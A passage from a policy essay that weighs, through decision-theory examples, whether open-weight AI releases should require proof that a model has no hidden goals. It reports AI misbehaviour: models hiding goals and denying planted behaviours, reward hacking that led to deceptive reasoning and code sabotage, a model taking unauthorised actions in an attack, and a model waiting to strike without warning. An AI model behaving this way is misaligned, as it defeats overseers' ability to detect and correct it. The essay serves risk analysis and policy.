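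Now suppose that a perfect test for hidden goals will exist by the second period. The developer could wait, give up the first period's benefit, and publish only if the model is sound. That is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9, so waiting is better than immediate release, even though immediate release has a positive value. Waiting has value here only because of the test. If the developer waited and learned nothing, publishing in the second period would be worth 10 − 15, or −5, so it would be better not to publish at all, and waiting would be worth 0.

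No real test is perfect. Suppose the test catches a share *d* of models with harmful hidden goals and never raises a false alarm. The developer then publishes with probability 1 − 0.1*d*, and the expected loss from harmful models that the test misses is 15(1 − *d*). Waiting and publishing after a pass is worth 10(1 − 0.1*d*) − 15(1 − *d*), or 14*d* − 5. This exceeds 5 only if *d* is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

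Comparing the loss from delay with the expected saving gives the same figure. Delay forfeits the first period's benefit of 10. Catching a bad model with the test saves 140, which is the loss of 150 less the benefit of 10 that the model would have brought. Since one model in ten is bad, the expected saving is 14*d*.

| Share of bad models the test catches | Value of waiting | Value of publishing now | Better choice |
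|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 5 | Wait |
| 80% | 6.2 | 5 | Wait |
| 71% | about 5 | 5 | Neither |
| 50% | 2 | 5 | Publish now |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | Publish now |

Release is equally irreversible in every row of the table, but the better choice varies from row to row. Irreversibility supports delay only to the extent that evidence about hidden goals will improve in the meantime. The argument for delay is therefore open to the same objection it was meant to answer, that nobody can show a model has no hidden goals. If next year's audits are no better than this year's, waiting a year keeps the option to withhold the weights but leaves no one better able to decide whether to release them.

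If the possible loss were large enough, releasing the weights would have negative expected value, and the developer should withhold them even if it expects to learn nothing by waiting. But that argument depends on the size of the harm rather than its irreversibility, and would apply to any activity with the same odds and stakes.

### Closed access during the wait

Suppose the developer sells access to the model through its own servers in the first period, while it waits. Users gain 6 instead of 10, because some of them need the weights. If the model has a harmful hidden goal, the loss is 20 instead of 150, because the developer can monitor the model and withdraw it. The closed period is then worth 6 − (0.1 × 20), or 4. Adding this to the value of publishing after a pass gives 14*d* − 1. This exceeds 5, the value of publishing at once, if *d* is greater than 3/7, or about 43 per cent, so a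 fairly poor test is now enough to make waiting the better choice.

A test that catches half of bad models isn't enough to make publishing the best choice in the second period, because the developer could also keep the model closed. Two closed periods are worth 8 without any test, which already beats 5. They are worth 8 + 1.4*d* if the developer also runs the test and withdraws the model when it fails. Publishing after a pass beats this only if *d* is greater than 5/7, the same figure as before. With this test, the developer should therefore not publish in either period.

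This conclusion depends on how well closed access substitutes for open weights. If users gained less than 4.5 per period from closed access, two closed periods without a test would be worth less than immediate publication. Someone who thinks open weights bring benefits that no hosted service can match will estimate a low gain from closed access.

The example also shows why a regulator might ask for more evidence before open release than before a closed launch. If we ignore the option of testing, a closed service is worth running as long as the chance of a harmful hidden goal is below 30 per cent, the point at which the expected loss (20 times the chance) equals the benefit of 6. Publishing is better than running a closed service only if the chance is below about 7 per cent. A regulator who cared equally about both kinds of launch would therefore still demand stronger evidence for the open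 one. This seems to me a sounder basis for the requirement than option value alone because it doesn't depend on audits getting better, though it does assume that closed access contains the harm. A regulator who thought failures like the attack on Hugging Face were common would have to raise the contained loss well above 20, which would narrow the gap between the two limits.

### Starting from today's audits

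So far, the developer who publishes now has not tested the model. In practice, it could run the best audit available today and publish only if the model passed. If that audit catches a share *d*₀ of bad models, this option is worth 5 + 13*d*₀. Waiting has to beat this higher figure, so the case for waiting depends on how much better the later audit will be.

The table shows the share of hidden goals that a later audit would have to catch for waiting to be better than releasing now. The second and third rows use the lowest and highest overall success rates from the AuditBench tests on planted behaviours, but nobody knows whether those rates apply to real hidden goals.

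| Share today's audit catches | Share needed later, if nobody uses the model meanwhile | Share needed later, with closed access meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 43% |
| 22.2% | 92% | 61% |
| 58% | No audit is good enough | 91% |

On these numbers, a fairly good audit weakens the case for waiting. If today's audit catches 58 per cent of bad models, publishing the ones that pass is worth about 12.5, compared with 9 for waiting a whole period for a perfect test. The developer should wait only if it can offer closed access in the meantime and expects the audit to improve a lot.

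That result shows that irreversibility doesn't justify waiting for the best evidence anyone might ever have, which may surprise people who think precaution means collecting as much evidence as possible. The result depends on the modest loss of 150, and a larger loss would reverse it.

### Releasing in stages

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) derives a similar arrangement from a formal model with two periods. A regulator first either allows full release or requires a beta test, in which only a limited group can use the system. It then looks at the results and either permits wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. This arrangement gives the best outcome for society in the model.

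The three economists explain why the decision shouldn't rest with developers, who don't bear the harm their systems do to other people. Economists usually recommend a tax in such cases. But in their model, developers are also more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic they are, so it can't set a tax that reliably produces the right amount of testing. As an example of a limited release, they cite Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. They say that when they first presented the paper, people often thought it implausible that a firm would hold back a product to learn about its risks.

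The paper's scheme relies on the regulator being able to withdraw the system after the first stage. That is possible only while access is closed, so open release has to come last. A beta test will reveal a hidden goal only if the goal affects what the system does for the test users. In the paper's model, short-run harm can differ from later harm, and some uncertainty remains after every test. An AI system that behaved well until it had more opportunity to do damage would be an extreme case of the gap between early and later harm.

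### Does time teach, or does use?

Two economic models of AI adoption reach opposite conclusions about delay, largely because they make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming.

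In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster is 20 per cent at the start. If a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology are then unable to stop using it. Their formula for updating beliefs implies that the chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent.

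If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because the possible damage grows along with it, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay at the beginning sacrifices relatively little. The decision-maker in the model is not risk-averse, so the caution comes entirely from irreversibility and learning. Acemoglu and Lensman present the model as a first attempt and warn that the values of its main parameters are very uncertain.

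They also assume that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and works out what happens if people learn from use instead. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering an existing harm equals the share of the economy that adopts AI in the first period, so people learn nothing if nobody adopts it.

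An invented example shows how much this changes. Suppose that AI has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, brings a benefit of 10 per period, and does damage of 110 per period if it is harmful. On average it loses 1 per period, so nobody should adopt it if they will learn nothing from doing so. But if adoption is reversible, full adoption in the first period loses 1 on average and reveals whether the technology is harmful, and people then keep it only if it is not. The expected total over two periods is −1 + (0.9 × 10), or 8.

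If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is worth −2, because people can't act on what they learn. Partial adoption can still be worthwhile. If a share *x* of the economy adopts at first, and the rest follows only if no harm appears, the value is −1 + 9*x* − 10*x*², which peaks at about 1 when *x* is 45 per cent. So even a pessimist facing an irreversible choice may have reason to adopt AI early in part of the economy. The next table gives Gans's general results, where an optimist is someone who would adopt AI even without the chance to learn.

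| | People learn from use | People learn in the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Adopt sooner | Learning makes no difference |
| Adoption is irreversible | Optimists adopt later; pessimists may adopt sooner | Optimists adopt later; pessimists don't change |

Gans's argument is a strong reason to let some people use a new model early. It is a much weaker reason to publish the weights, because a developer can limit a closed service to 45 per cent of its possible users but can't limit the use of a published file. If the weights were published in the invented case, the only choices would be full adoption at −2 and no adoption at 0.

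### Which kind of learning applies to hidden goals

Fisher and Hanemann had drawn the same distinction in 1985, in a reply to economists who had pointed out that development can itself produce information. Their example of this was oil off the California coast, where only drilling can show whether there is enough to sell. They thought most environmental questions were different. Biologists, for example, can study whether a plant has medical uses without clearing the land it grows on. They added that even when development is needed to learn something, a small amount may be enough, such as a few exploratory wells.

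Auditors can improve their methods without the developer publishing anything new, so much of what people could learn about hidden goals is like the botanists' research. But Gans says that lab learning works when the lab resembles the world, as it roughly does for medicines and building materials, and works less well when AI interacts with human behaviour. Lab results are even less reliable if a model can recognise a test. Limited closed access is like an exploratory well, because it shows how a model behaves with real users.

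Both economic models also count a lack of visible harm as evidence of safety. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, and in Gans's, full adoption is certain to reveal any harm that exists. That is reasonable for the dangers Gans mainly has in mind, such as job losses and misinformation, which tend to be visible once they occur. It may be wrong for an AI model that conceals a goal until it has a better opportunity to act on it, because people would see no harm in the meantime whether or not the model had such a goal. They would then learn little from waiting or from wide use, and would have to rely on better ways of inspecting the model. This weakens Gans's case for early adoption and Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay about equally.

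### When waiting can't be undone either

Critics of the requirement can point out that withholding a model also has permanent effects. If a developer delays release by a year, the people the model would have helped during that year don't get that help back. The OECD says more generally that the costs of a protective policy can be as irreversible as the harm it prevents, such as a company's investment in equipment that has only one use.

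The worked example already counts the benefits lost during the delay (the 10 that waiting gives up), but not harm that continues after the hold ends, such as businesses' continuing dependence on closed services. If this lasting harm is *K*, waiting for a perfect test is worth 9 − *K*, which is worse than immediate release when *K* is more than 4. Closed access during the wait raises that threshold to 8, but it may also raise *K*, because businesses can come to depend on the closed services.

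This objection weakens the argument from irreversibility, and could defeat it for a model with modest risks and a large effect on competition. It usually has less force than the corresponding point about release, because release is harder to reverse than a loss of competition. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, suggests judging reversibility by whether an effect would fade by itself and whether people could undo it if they tried. A government can break up a dominant company, at some expense, but it can't recall released weights.

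### When others publish first

A developer may also doubt that waiting preserves anything, because a rival could publish a similar model in the meantime. Anthropic says that distillation (training a model on the outputs of a more capable one) can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. It concludes that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to some testing out of self-interest.

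The effect of a rival's release on the argument depends on what the rival publishes. Suppose it publishes a separately trained model that gives users 8 of the 10 units of benefit per period. Publishing the first developer's model then adds only 2 per period, or 4 in total. If a single copy could do all the harm, the expected loss is still 15, so immediate release is worth 4 − 15 = −11. If the harm is proportional to the number of users and also falls by four-fifths, every figure in the example shrinks by the same proportion and the choice doesn't change. The rival's release doesn't make publishing more urgent in either case. It would only if users were switching to a riskier model that the first developer's model could have displaced.

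The objection is far stronger if the same weights get out anyway, through theft or a leak. Suppose this happens with probability *q* while the developer waits for a perfect test. A leaked model gives its users a benefit of 10 in the second period and causes an expected loss of 15, so waiting is worth 9 − 14*q*. Waiting beats immediate release only if *q* is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Once the weights are circulating, waiting no longer preserves any option, so the argument from irreversibility fails for that model. A developer that asks for time to study its model therefore also needs good security.

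If only one country adopts the requirement, delaying release still keeps any hidden goals in its own models from spreading, but not those in foreign models, and its developers bear the cost of the delay. The country still has a reason to adopt the requirement, though it achieves less than it would if other countries did the same.

### When the model goes out of date

Copies of a published model last indefinitely, but most people stop using it when a better one appears, so the effects of release fade without anyone recalling the weights. If a hidden goal causes harm gradually, over years of ordinary use, people will stop using the model before all of that harm occurs. In the worked example, waiting for a perfect test is better than releasing immediately only if the loss is more than 110. The original loss was 150, so if users switched early enough to avoid more than about a quarter of it,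 the developer should publish now.

Obsolescence helps much less if the harm comes early, or if one person running one old copy is enough to cause it. A hidden goal can also outlast its model if newer models inherit it. But defenders' tools improve, so an old model that tries to break into a well-maintained system may become less dangerous each year. The objection therefore defeats the irreversibility argument when a hidden goal does slow, widespread damage, such as adding occasional flaws to code, as long as users move to newer models and those models don't inherit the goal. It only weakens the argument when a goal could cause sudden damage.

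Delay also loses more of the benefits when a model will soon be obsolete. Suppose the benefits still total 20 but arrive mostly in the first period, because a newer model will replace this one in the second. If more than about 72 per cent of them arrive in the first period, releasing immediately is better than waiting, even if the test is perfect. The loss from a hold therefore depends less on its length in months than on how much of the model's useful life it takes up.

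## Do catastrophic outcomes justify an unequal burden?

If the possible loss is large enough, a developer should withhold a model even if it expects to learn nothing by waiting. Supporters of the no-hidden-goals requirement argue that publishing a dangerous model could be far worse than holding back a safe one, so developers should have to meet a high standard of proof. Decision theory supports a version of this argument, but taken further, the argument would support a ban on release regardless of the evidence.

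### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can err by letting a developer release a model with a harmful hidden goal, or by blocking the release of a model without one. Suppose the first mistake causes a loss *L* and the second forgoes a benefit *B*. If the chance of a harmful hidden goal is *p*, releasing the model brings an average gain of (1 − *p*)*B* and an average loss of *pL*. The gain exceeds the loss only if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*).

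Criminal courts reason in much the same way. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, this means a court should convict only if the chance of innocence is below 1 in 11.

The table below uses a *B* of 1 and the assumption from earlier examples that 5 per cent of models have a harmful hidden goal before any audit. The last column shows how many planted goals an audit would have to find in a row before testers could be 95 per cent confident that it catches the required share.

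| Loss from a bad release | Highest acceptable chance of a harmful goal | Share of such goals the audit must catch | Planted goals found without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | No audit needed | None |
| 99 | 1% | 81% | About 15 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 98% | About 160 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 99.8% | About 1,600 |

AuditBench has 56 models, so researchers could already check whether an audit is good enough for a 1 per cent limit, at least for planted goals. A limit of 0.01 per cent would require nearly thirty times as many models, and real hidden goals might still be harder to find than planted ones.

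The formula also affects who should bear the burden of proof. When neither side has useful evidence, the regulator has only its starting estimate. If that is 5 per cent and the limit is 1 per cent, the model stays private until the developer produces evidence. If the starting estimate is 0.5 per cent, the developer may publish unless someone else produces evidence against the model. High stakes therefore put the burden on the developer only if the starting estimate is above the limit, and nobody has a reliable starting estimate for hidden goals.

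As *L* grows without limit, the acceptable chance falls to zero. No audit can reduce *p* to zero, so anyone who thinks the possible loss is unlimited should ask for a ban instead of an audit, because no audit result could change the decision.

However, *L* is an average over everything a harmful hidden goal might do, and many such goals might do only modest damage. Suppose that one in 10,000 would cause a catastrophe a million times as large as the benefit of release, and that the rest would cause very little harm. *L* is then about 100, and the limit is about 1 per cent. Setting the standard therefore requires an estimate of how often a hidden goal would lead to the worst case, as well as how severe that case would be.

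### Paying extra to avoid the worst

Sunstein rejects strong precaution in general but defends a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which he set out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). In its mildest form, regulators should weigh an unlikely catastrophe at its full expected value. A one-in-a-million chance of 100 million deaths amounts to 100 expected deaths, but people often treat such a small chance as zero.

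Stronger forms of the precautionary principle give catastrophes more weight than their expected value alone would. One disaster that kills 100 million people may be worse than many accidents that kill the same number in total, because it could destroy the institutions that would normally help survivors. Societies may also want to insure against the worst outcomes, as households do against fire. Sunstein still expects regulators to consider what the insurance costs and whether it creates catastrophic risks of its own.

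*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for taking more precaution than expected value would justify. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of acting without known probabilities, while risk-avoidance gives worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. The article argues that risk-avoidance is the better basis for precaution. If missing probabilities were the only reason for extra caution about hidden goals, an audit with a known miss rate would remove that reason. Risk-avoidance would still justify a stricter limit after the audit than expected value alone would.

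That stricter limit need not be extreme. One simple risk-avoiding rule starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement on it, multiplied by the square of the chance of that improvement. With *B* at 1 and *L* at 99, the value of publishing is −99 + 100(1 − *p*)², which is positive only if *p* is below about 0.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under the ordinary calculation. A society that dislikes risk this much should therefore set the limit on *p* at roughly half the ordinary level, which a developer could still meet.

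### Choosing the best worst case

The maximin rule goes much further, requiring people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option is worth 7 or 6 and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin requires the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even though the second could be worth more than twice as much.

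For open weights, the worst outcome is 0 if the developer withholds the model and −99 if it publishes, so maximin favours withholding. This holds even if the chance of harm is one in a billion, because the rule ignores probability. Some economists prefer minimax regret because it gives weight to forgone benefits, but it has the same problem. It minimises the largest gap between what people get and what the best choice would have given them. That gap is 99 for publishing a harmful model and 1 for withholding a safe one, so this rule also favours withholding, whatever the probability of harm.

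The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is a poor general rule. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defends it only under four conditions he adapts from John Rawls.

| Gardiner's condition | Does it hold for publishing a capable model? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can estimate the likelihoods reliably. | Largely, because nobody knows how many real hidden goals audits miss. |
| The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. | Doubtful. Security teams and researchers may care a good deal, though less if they can use the model on its developer's servers. |
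| The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes. | Only if a hidden goal in a published model could cause a catastrophe. |
| Those outcomes are realistic. | Disputed. |

The second condition is the most problematic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aldred interprets it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On that reading, earlier access to a useful model can't compensate for a risk of human extinction. But release can also save lives, for example by helping a hospital fend off an attack, and it is much harder to argue that decision-makers should care little about those lives.

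The third condition is that the minimum maximin guarantees must be acceptable, but keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee much if the developer runs the same model on its own servers. If a closed model could escape and do equally catastrophic harm, the worst case is the same whether or not the weights are released, and maximin gives no reason to prefer closed access. Gardiner's argument therefore supports shelving a model more clearly than it supports selling access to it.

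*There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's project. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation and argues that they match people's intuitions better than his principle does, and that no single rule captures them all. If that is right, a regulator who finds that one of Gardiner's conditions fails can no longer use one argument for maximin but may have other good reasons for caution.

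### Repeated bets

Nassim Taleb, known for his work on rare events, and four co-authors make a different argument in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They focus on ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who risks everything on each bet will eventually go broke, even if every bet is favourable. If each bet carries a chance *r* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. LSE's *Risky Business* applies this reasoning to technology, arguing that a species that keeps taking such risks is practically certain to ruin itself.

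| Chance of ruin per release | After 10 releases | After 100 releases | After 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Taleb and his co-authors restrict the argument to harm that can spread through a whole system. They treat a nuclear accident as local but genetically modified crops as potentially global. Where ruin is possible, they put the burden on the proponent to show with near-certainty that the activity is safe.

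Published weights have some of the features they worry about. If a model has a hidden goal, every exact copy has it too, so one trigger could set off thousands of copies at once, and people can spread the file faster than anyone can trace it. But a model needs computers and electricity to run, and unlike a plant, it doesn't multiply unless people copy it or it becomes able to copy itself.

Limiting the risk of each release doesn't limit the total risk. To keep the chance of ruin below 1 per cent over 100 releases, a government would have to hold each one to about 0.01 per cent. The chance of a hidden goal could be higher than that, because most hidden goals wouldn't cause ruin. If 1 per cent of published models had a harmful hidden goal, and one in 1,000 of those led to ruin, the total risk of ruin over 100 releases would be about 0.1 per cent.

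Eventual ruin is also certain only if the risk stays above some fixed level. If the first release carried a 1 per cent risk and each later one half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. Better audits and defences could lower the risk per release in this way, but growing capability raises it, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman modeled disasters whose size nobody can bound from past experience. When people have few observations, they are uncertain even about how much outcomes vary, and this uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed.

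Weitzman (2011) describes a race between how quickly probabilities fall in the tail and how quickly damages rise, and the expected loss depends on which is faster. Suppose that a disaster of size 10 has a chance of one in ten, and that each tenfold increase in size makes a disaster ten times less likely. Disasters of size 10, 100, 1,000 and so on then each add 1 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If each tenfold increase made a disaster a hundred times less likely, the contributions would be 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, for a total of about 1.11.

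Weitzman's dismal theorem gives conditions under which the expected loss is unlimited. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis then stops giving useful guidance, because it seems to imply that society should pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. It requires a fat tail and harm to people's welfare that grows without limit as their consumption falls towards zero. Weitzman wrote in 2011 that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical details.

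Open-weight release doesn't clearly meet the theorem's conditions, since the number of people alive limits how many deaths a model could cause. But that limit is so high that it gives regulators little practical help. Suppose that publishing a model would either save 1,000 lives or kill all 8 billion people. Publishing is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is below about one in 8 million. Counting future generations too would make that threshold even lower. An audit can't measure risk that precisely, so a developer would also have to argue that the model lacks the means to cause extinction or that other people could stop it.

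Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* reports that in Nordhaus's later work, the right response to such events depends partly on their probability, attitudes to risk, and whether society can use new knowledge to prevent them. A government can change its climate policy as evidence accumulates, but it has fewer ways to correct a bad open-weight release. Nordhaus's reply is therefore somewhat less reassuring for open weights than for climate.

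### Catastrophes on both sides

Each of these arguments gives great weight to a catastrophe caused by release. In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson asked what happens if someone can also imagine a catastrophe caused by the precaution. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain that he was criticizing a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe requires a remedy.

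Manson compares this principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. Critics reply that God might instead punish people who believe out of self-interest, so the mere possibility of hell supports belief and unbelief equally. Similarly, someone can always imagine a precaution leading to disaster. A withheld model might have helped doctors stop a pandemic, or a company with the only advanced models might use them to seize power.

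Let *r* be the chance that publishing leads to a catastrophe of size *L*, and let *w* be the chance that withholding does. Publishing is better when (*r* − *w*)*L* is less than its ordinary benefit *B*. A large enough catastrophe therefore makes withholding the better choice if *r* is greater than *w*, but if *w* is greater, publishing is better however large the catastrophe is.

Suppose the catastrophe is 10 million times as large as the benefit. If *r* is two in a million and *w* is one in a million, the extra expected loss from publishing is ten times the benefit, so the developer should withhold the model. If the two chances are swapped, it should publish. Very high stakes make ordinary benefits almost irrelevant, so the decision depends on a tiny difference between two chances that nobody can measure. High stakes therefore don't favour caution in themselves.

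In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik makes a related objection to assuming the worst. He imagines two new pesticides, each tested in only one preliminary study. The first looks very likely to cause cancer and the second doesn't. A regulator who assumes the worst until someone proves otherwise must treat them alike, while one who uses rough probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.4, can concentrate on the first.

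Yet Tomasik also thinks that expected values justify a good deal of caution about new and transformative technologies, since a short delay does little harm compared with the lasting damage a serious mistake could do. Manson's objection doesn't apply to this argument for an unequal burden, because it compares estimates for both options instead of relying on a bare possibility.

### Estimates that nobody can check

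Expected values require probabilities, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has usable ones for human extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways of estimating a risk. The first uses records of similar events, as insurers do, but there are no past extinctions by AI. The second uses well-tested theory, as astronomers do to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement. Forecasters can show that their judgement is good on common events, but no track record can distinguish a forecaster who is right about one-in-a-hundred risks from one who overstates them a hundredfold.

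Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strong against any rule that depends on a precise chance of extinction, including the one-in-8-million limit above. It is weaker against estimates of hidden goals, which researchers can improve by testing audits and studying how training produces goals. The criticism also applies to low estimates of extinction risk, because nobody can show that the chance is one in a billion any more than they can show that it is 5 per cent. Brooks wants confident evidence of a risk before governments restrict open models, so his rule allows release whenever the evidence is poor, even if nobody can show that the risk is low. That may be the right default, but like the opposite default, it needs an argument about how bad it would be to restrict a safe model or release a dangerous one.

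Defenders of precaution usually answer both Manson and the sceptics about numbers with a plausibility threshold, which requires a threat to have some scientific support before it counts. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, applies a second rule only if a threat passes this test. Under that rule, a larger catastrophe needs less evidence to justify precautions and can shift the burden of proof. Without that order, someone could justify any restriction by imagining a bad enough disaster. Hopster's example is the fear that 5G phone networks damage people's health. The fear has no credible scientific basis, so the lower standard of evidence doesn't apply, however terrible the alleged effects.

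Hopster also argues that regulators should rely on cost-benefit analysis where the evidence is clear, and on precaution only where the evidence is unclear but the threat is a real possibility. For AI models, this suggests that a regulator could start with a precautionary rule and move to cost-benefit analysis once it knows how often audits miss hidden goals.

The right threshold of evidence is hard to determine. Turner and Hartzell point out that if the slightest indication of harm is enough, every risky activity qualifies. If regulators demand too much evidence, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. A reasonable threshold for hidden goals would require a known mechanism and some experimental support, but not proof that a particular model has such a goal.

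### Do hidden goals pass?

The threat has three parts, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. First, a model must be able to have a goal that ordinary testing doesn't reveal. The AuditBench models show that this is possible, since they deny their planted behaviours when asked.

Second, training must sometimes produce such a goal without anyone planting it. The most relevant experiment is in Anthropic's 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to reason deceptively about its aims and to sabotage code, which nobody had trained it to do. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversational tests, but some of the bad behaviour persisted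 when it worked as an agent.

That result nearly fits the definition of a hidden goal, because a developer who relied on conversational tests would have missed the problem. However, the researchers had chosen tasks they knew the model could cheat on and had told it how. They also found the behaviour fairly easily once they tested the model as an agent. The experiment shows that training can produce concealed misbehaviour by a known route, but not how often this happens in models that companies release.

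The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that capable models can take serious unauthorised actions to complete a task, but trying to score well on a test isn't evidence of a concealed long-term aim.

Third, the model must be able and disposed to turn the goal into a catastrophe. This condition has the least evidence. Uuk and colleagues graded loss of control "weakly plausible" before the newest models appeared. Those models are more capable, but that doesn't establish that they would use their abilities to cause a catastrophe.

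On this evidence, serious harm from hidden goals meets a reasonable threshold of plausibility, at least for models that work as agents with access to important systems. Global catastrophe from a hidden goal is a borderline case. Unlike the fear of 5G, it has a describable mechanism and some evidence for the early steps, but the last step rests mainly on argument. Someone who accepts such a catastrophe as a real possibility has good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, but not to require zero risk.

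### Could one open release cause a catastrophe?

The last step also depends on which other models exist when the weights are released. The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, is neutral about open weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he argues that open models add only a limited takeover threat because the best closed models stay about six months ahead. If the closed models are aligned, meaning they reliably do what their developers intend, they will have those six months to warn people about the danger and help them prepare. He expects defenders to keep the advantage afterwards. He also notes that people who download a model generally lack the computing power to make it much more capable.

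Estimates of the lead vary, and some are less favourable to Alexander's argument. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, it used an index that combines many benchmarks and estimated an average lag of about three months. Newer open and closed models have come out since then. Anthropic's estimate of "a few months" for Chinese developers is compatible with either three months or Alexander's six.

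All these figures are imperfect measures of defenders' lead. Benchmarks compare general ability, but an open model could lag in mathematics while nearly matching closed models at hacking. On the other hand, companies also have unreleased models, such as the internal prototype that took part in the July attack, so defenders' true lead may be longer than public comparisons suggest.

The argument depends even more on the closed models being aligned. Alexander states this as a condition but doesn't claim it holds, since he thinks nobody yet knows how to align AI. He says that if the closed models are dangerous, open-weight hobbyists aren't ruining a situation that was otherwise under control. That is true, but an open release can still add to the danger. Suppose closed models have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and an open release independently has a 1 per cent chance. Together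 they have a 20.8 per cent chance, so the release adds four-fifths of the risk it would have added if the closed models were safe.

Even if the closed models are aligned, testing one in March can show what open models will be able to do in September, but not whether a particular open model will have a hidden goal. That depends on how its developer trained it. To check for one, people would have to use the more capable closed models to examine the new model itself, and doing so would help most before its release.

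Alexander's political advice has a similar limit. He would let small disasters persuade governments to act on hacking and bioterrorism, because he expects milder attacks to come before the worst ones. He makes an exception for takeover by a superintelligent AI, because the AI would try to give no warning until it was ready to strike. A model with a concealed goal resembles that exception more than a criminal with a hacking tool. His neutrality about open weights therefore depends mainly on trustworthy closed models being ahead of open ones.

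If that lead exists, it is a reason to ask for less evidence about models well behind the frontier. Suppose stronger defences make a hidden goal in an older model one-tenth as damaging on average. With *B* at 1, *L* falls from 99 to 9.9, and the highest acceptable chance of a harmful goal rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. This higher limit doesn't apply to a model at the frontier, because no more capable model is available to contain it.

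## What could developers be asked to show instead, and what do current rules ask?

Nobody can yet show that a highly capable model has no hidden goals. A legislature could still ask developers for something less, such as the results of a good audit or a reasoned estimate of the risk. It could also require this evidence without placing the burden of proof on developers, which would determine who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

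### Producing evidence and persuading

Lawyers distinguish a duty to produce evidence (the burden of production) from a duty to persuade (the burden of persuasion). Under American employment law, once a worker presents basic facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to produce a lawful reason for its decision, since the employer knows best why it acted. But the worker must still persuade the court that the real reason was discrimination, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

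A duty to produce would require the developer of an open-weight model to audit it, report the results and let outsiders examine the weights and training data. If the developer had a duty to persuade instead, it could not release the weights until it had satisfied the regulator.

Suppose that, of the 1,000 invented models, 50 have a harmful hidden goal and only the developer can run a good audit. The audit catches 58 per cent of harmful goals, the best overall rate in AuditBench, and raises no false alarms. If the burden of proof is on the developer, it must show that the risk is below 1 per cent, whereas if the burden is on the government, it must identify a hidden goal in the particular model.

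| Who must produce evidence | Who must persuade | Harmful models released | Sound models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Government | 50 | 950 |
| Developer | Government | 21 | 950 |
| Developer | Developer | 0 | 0 |

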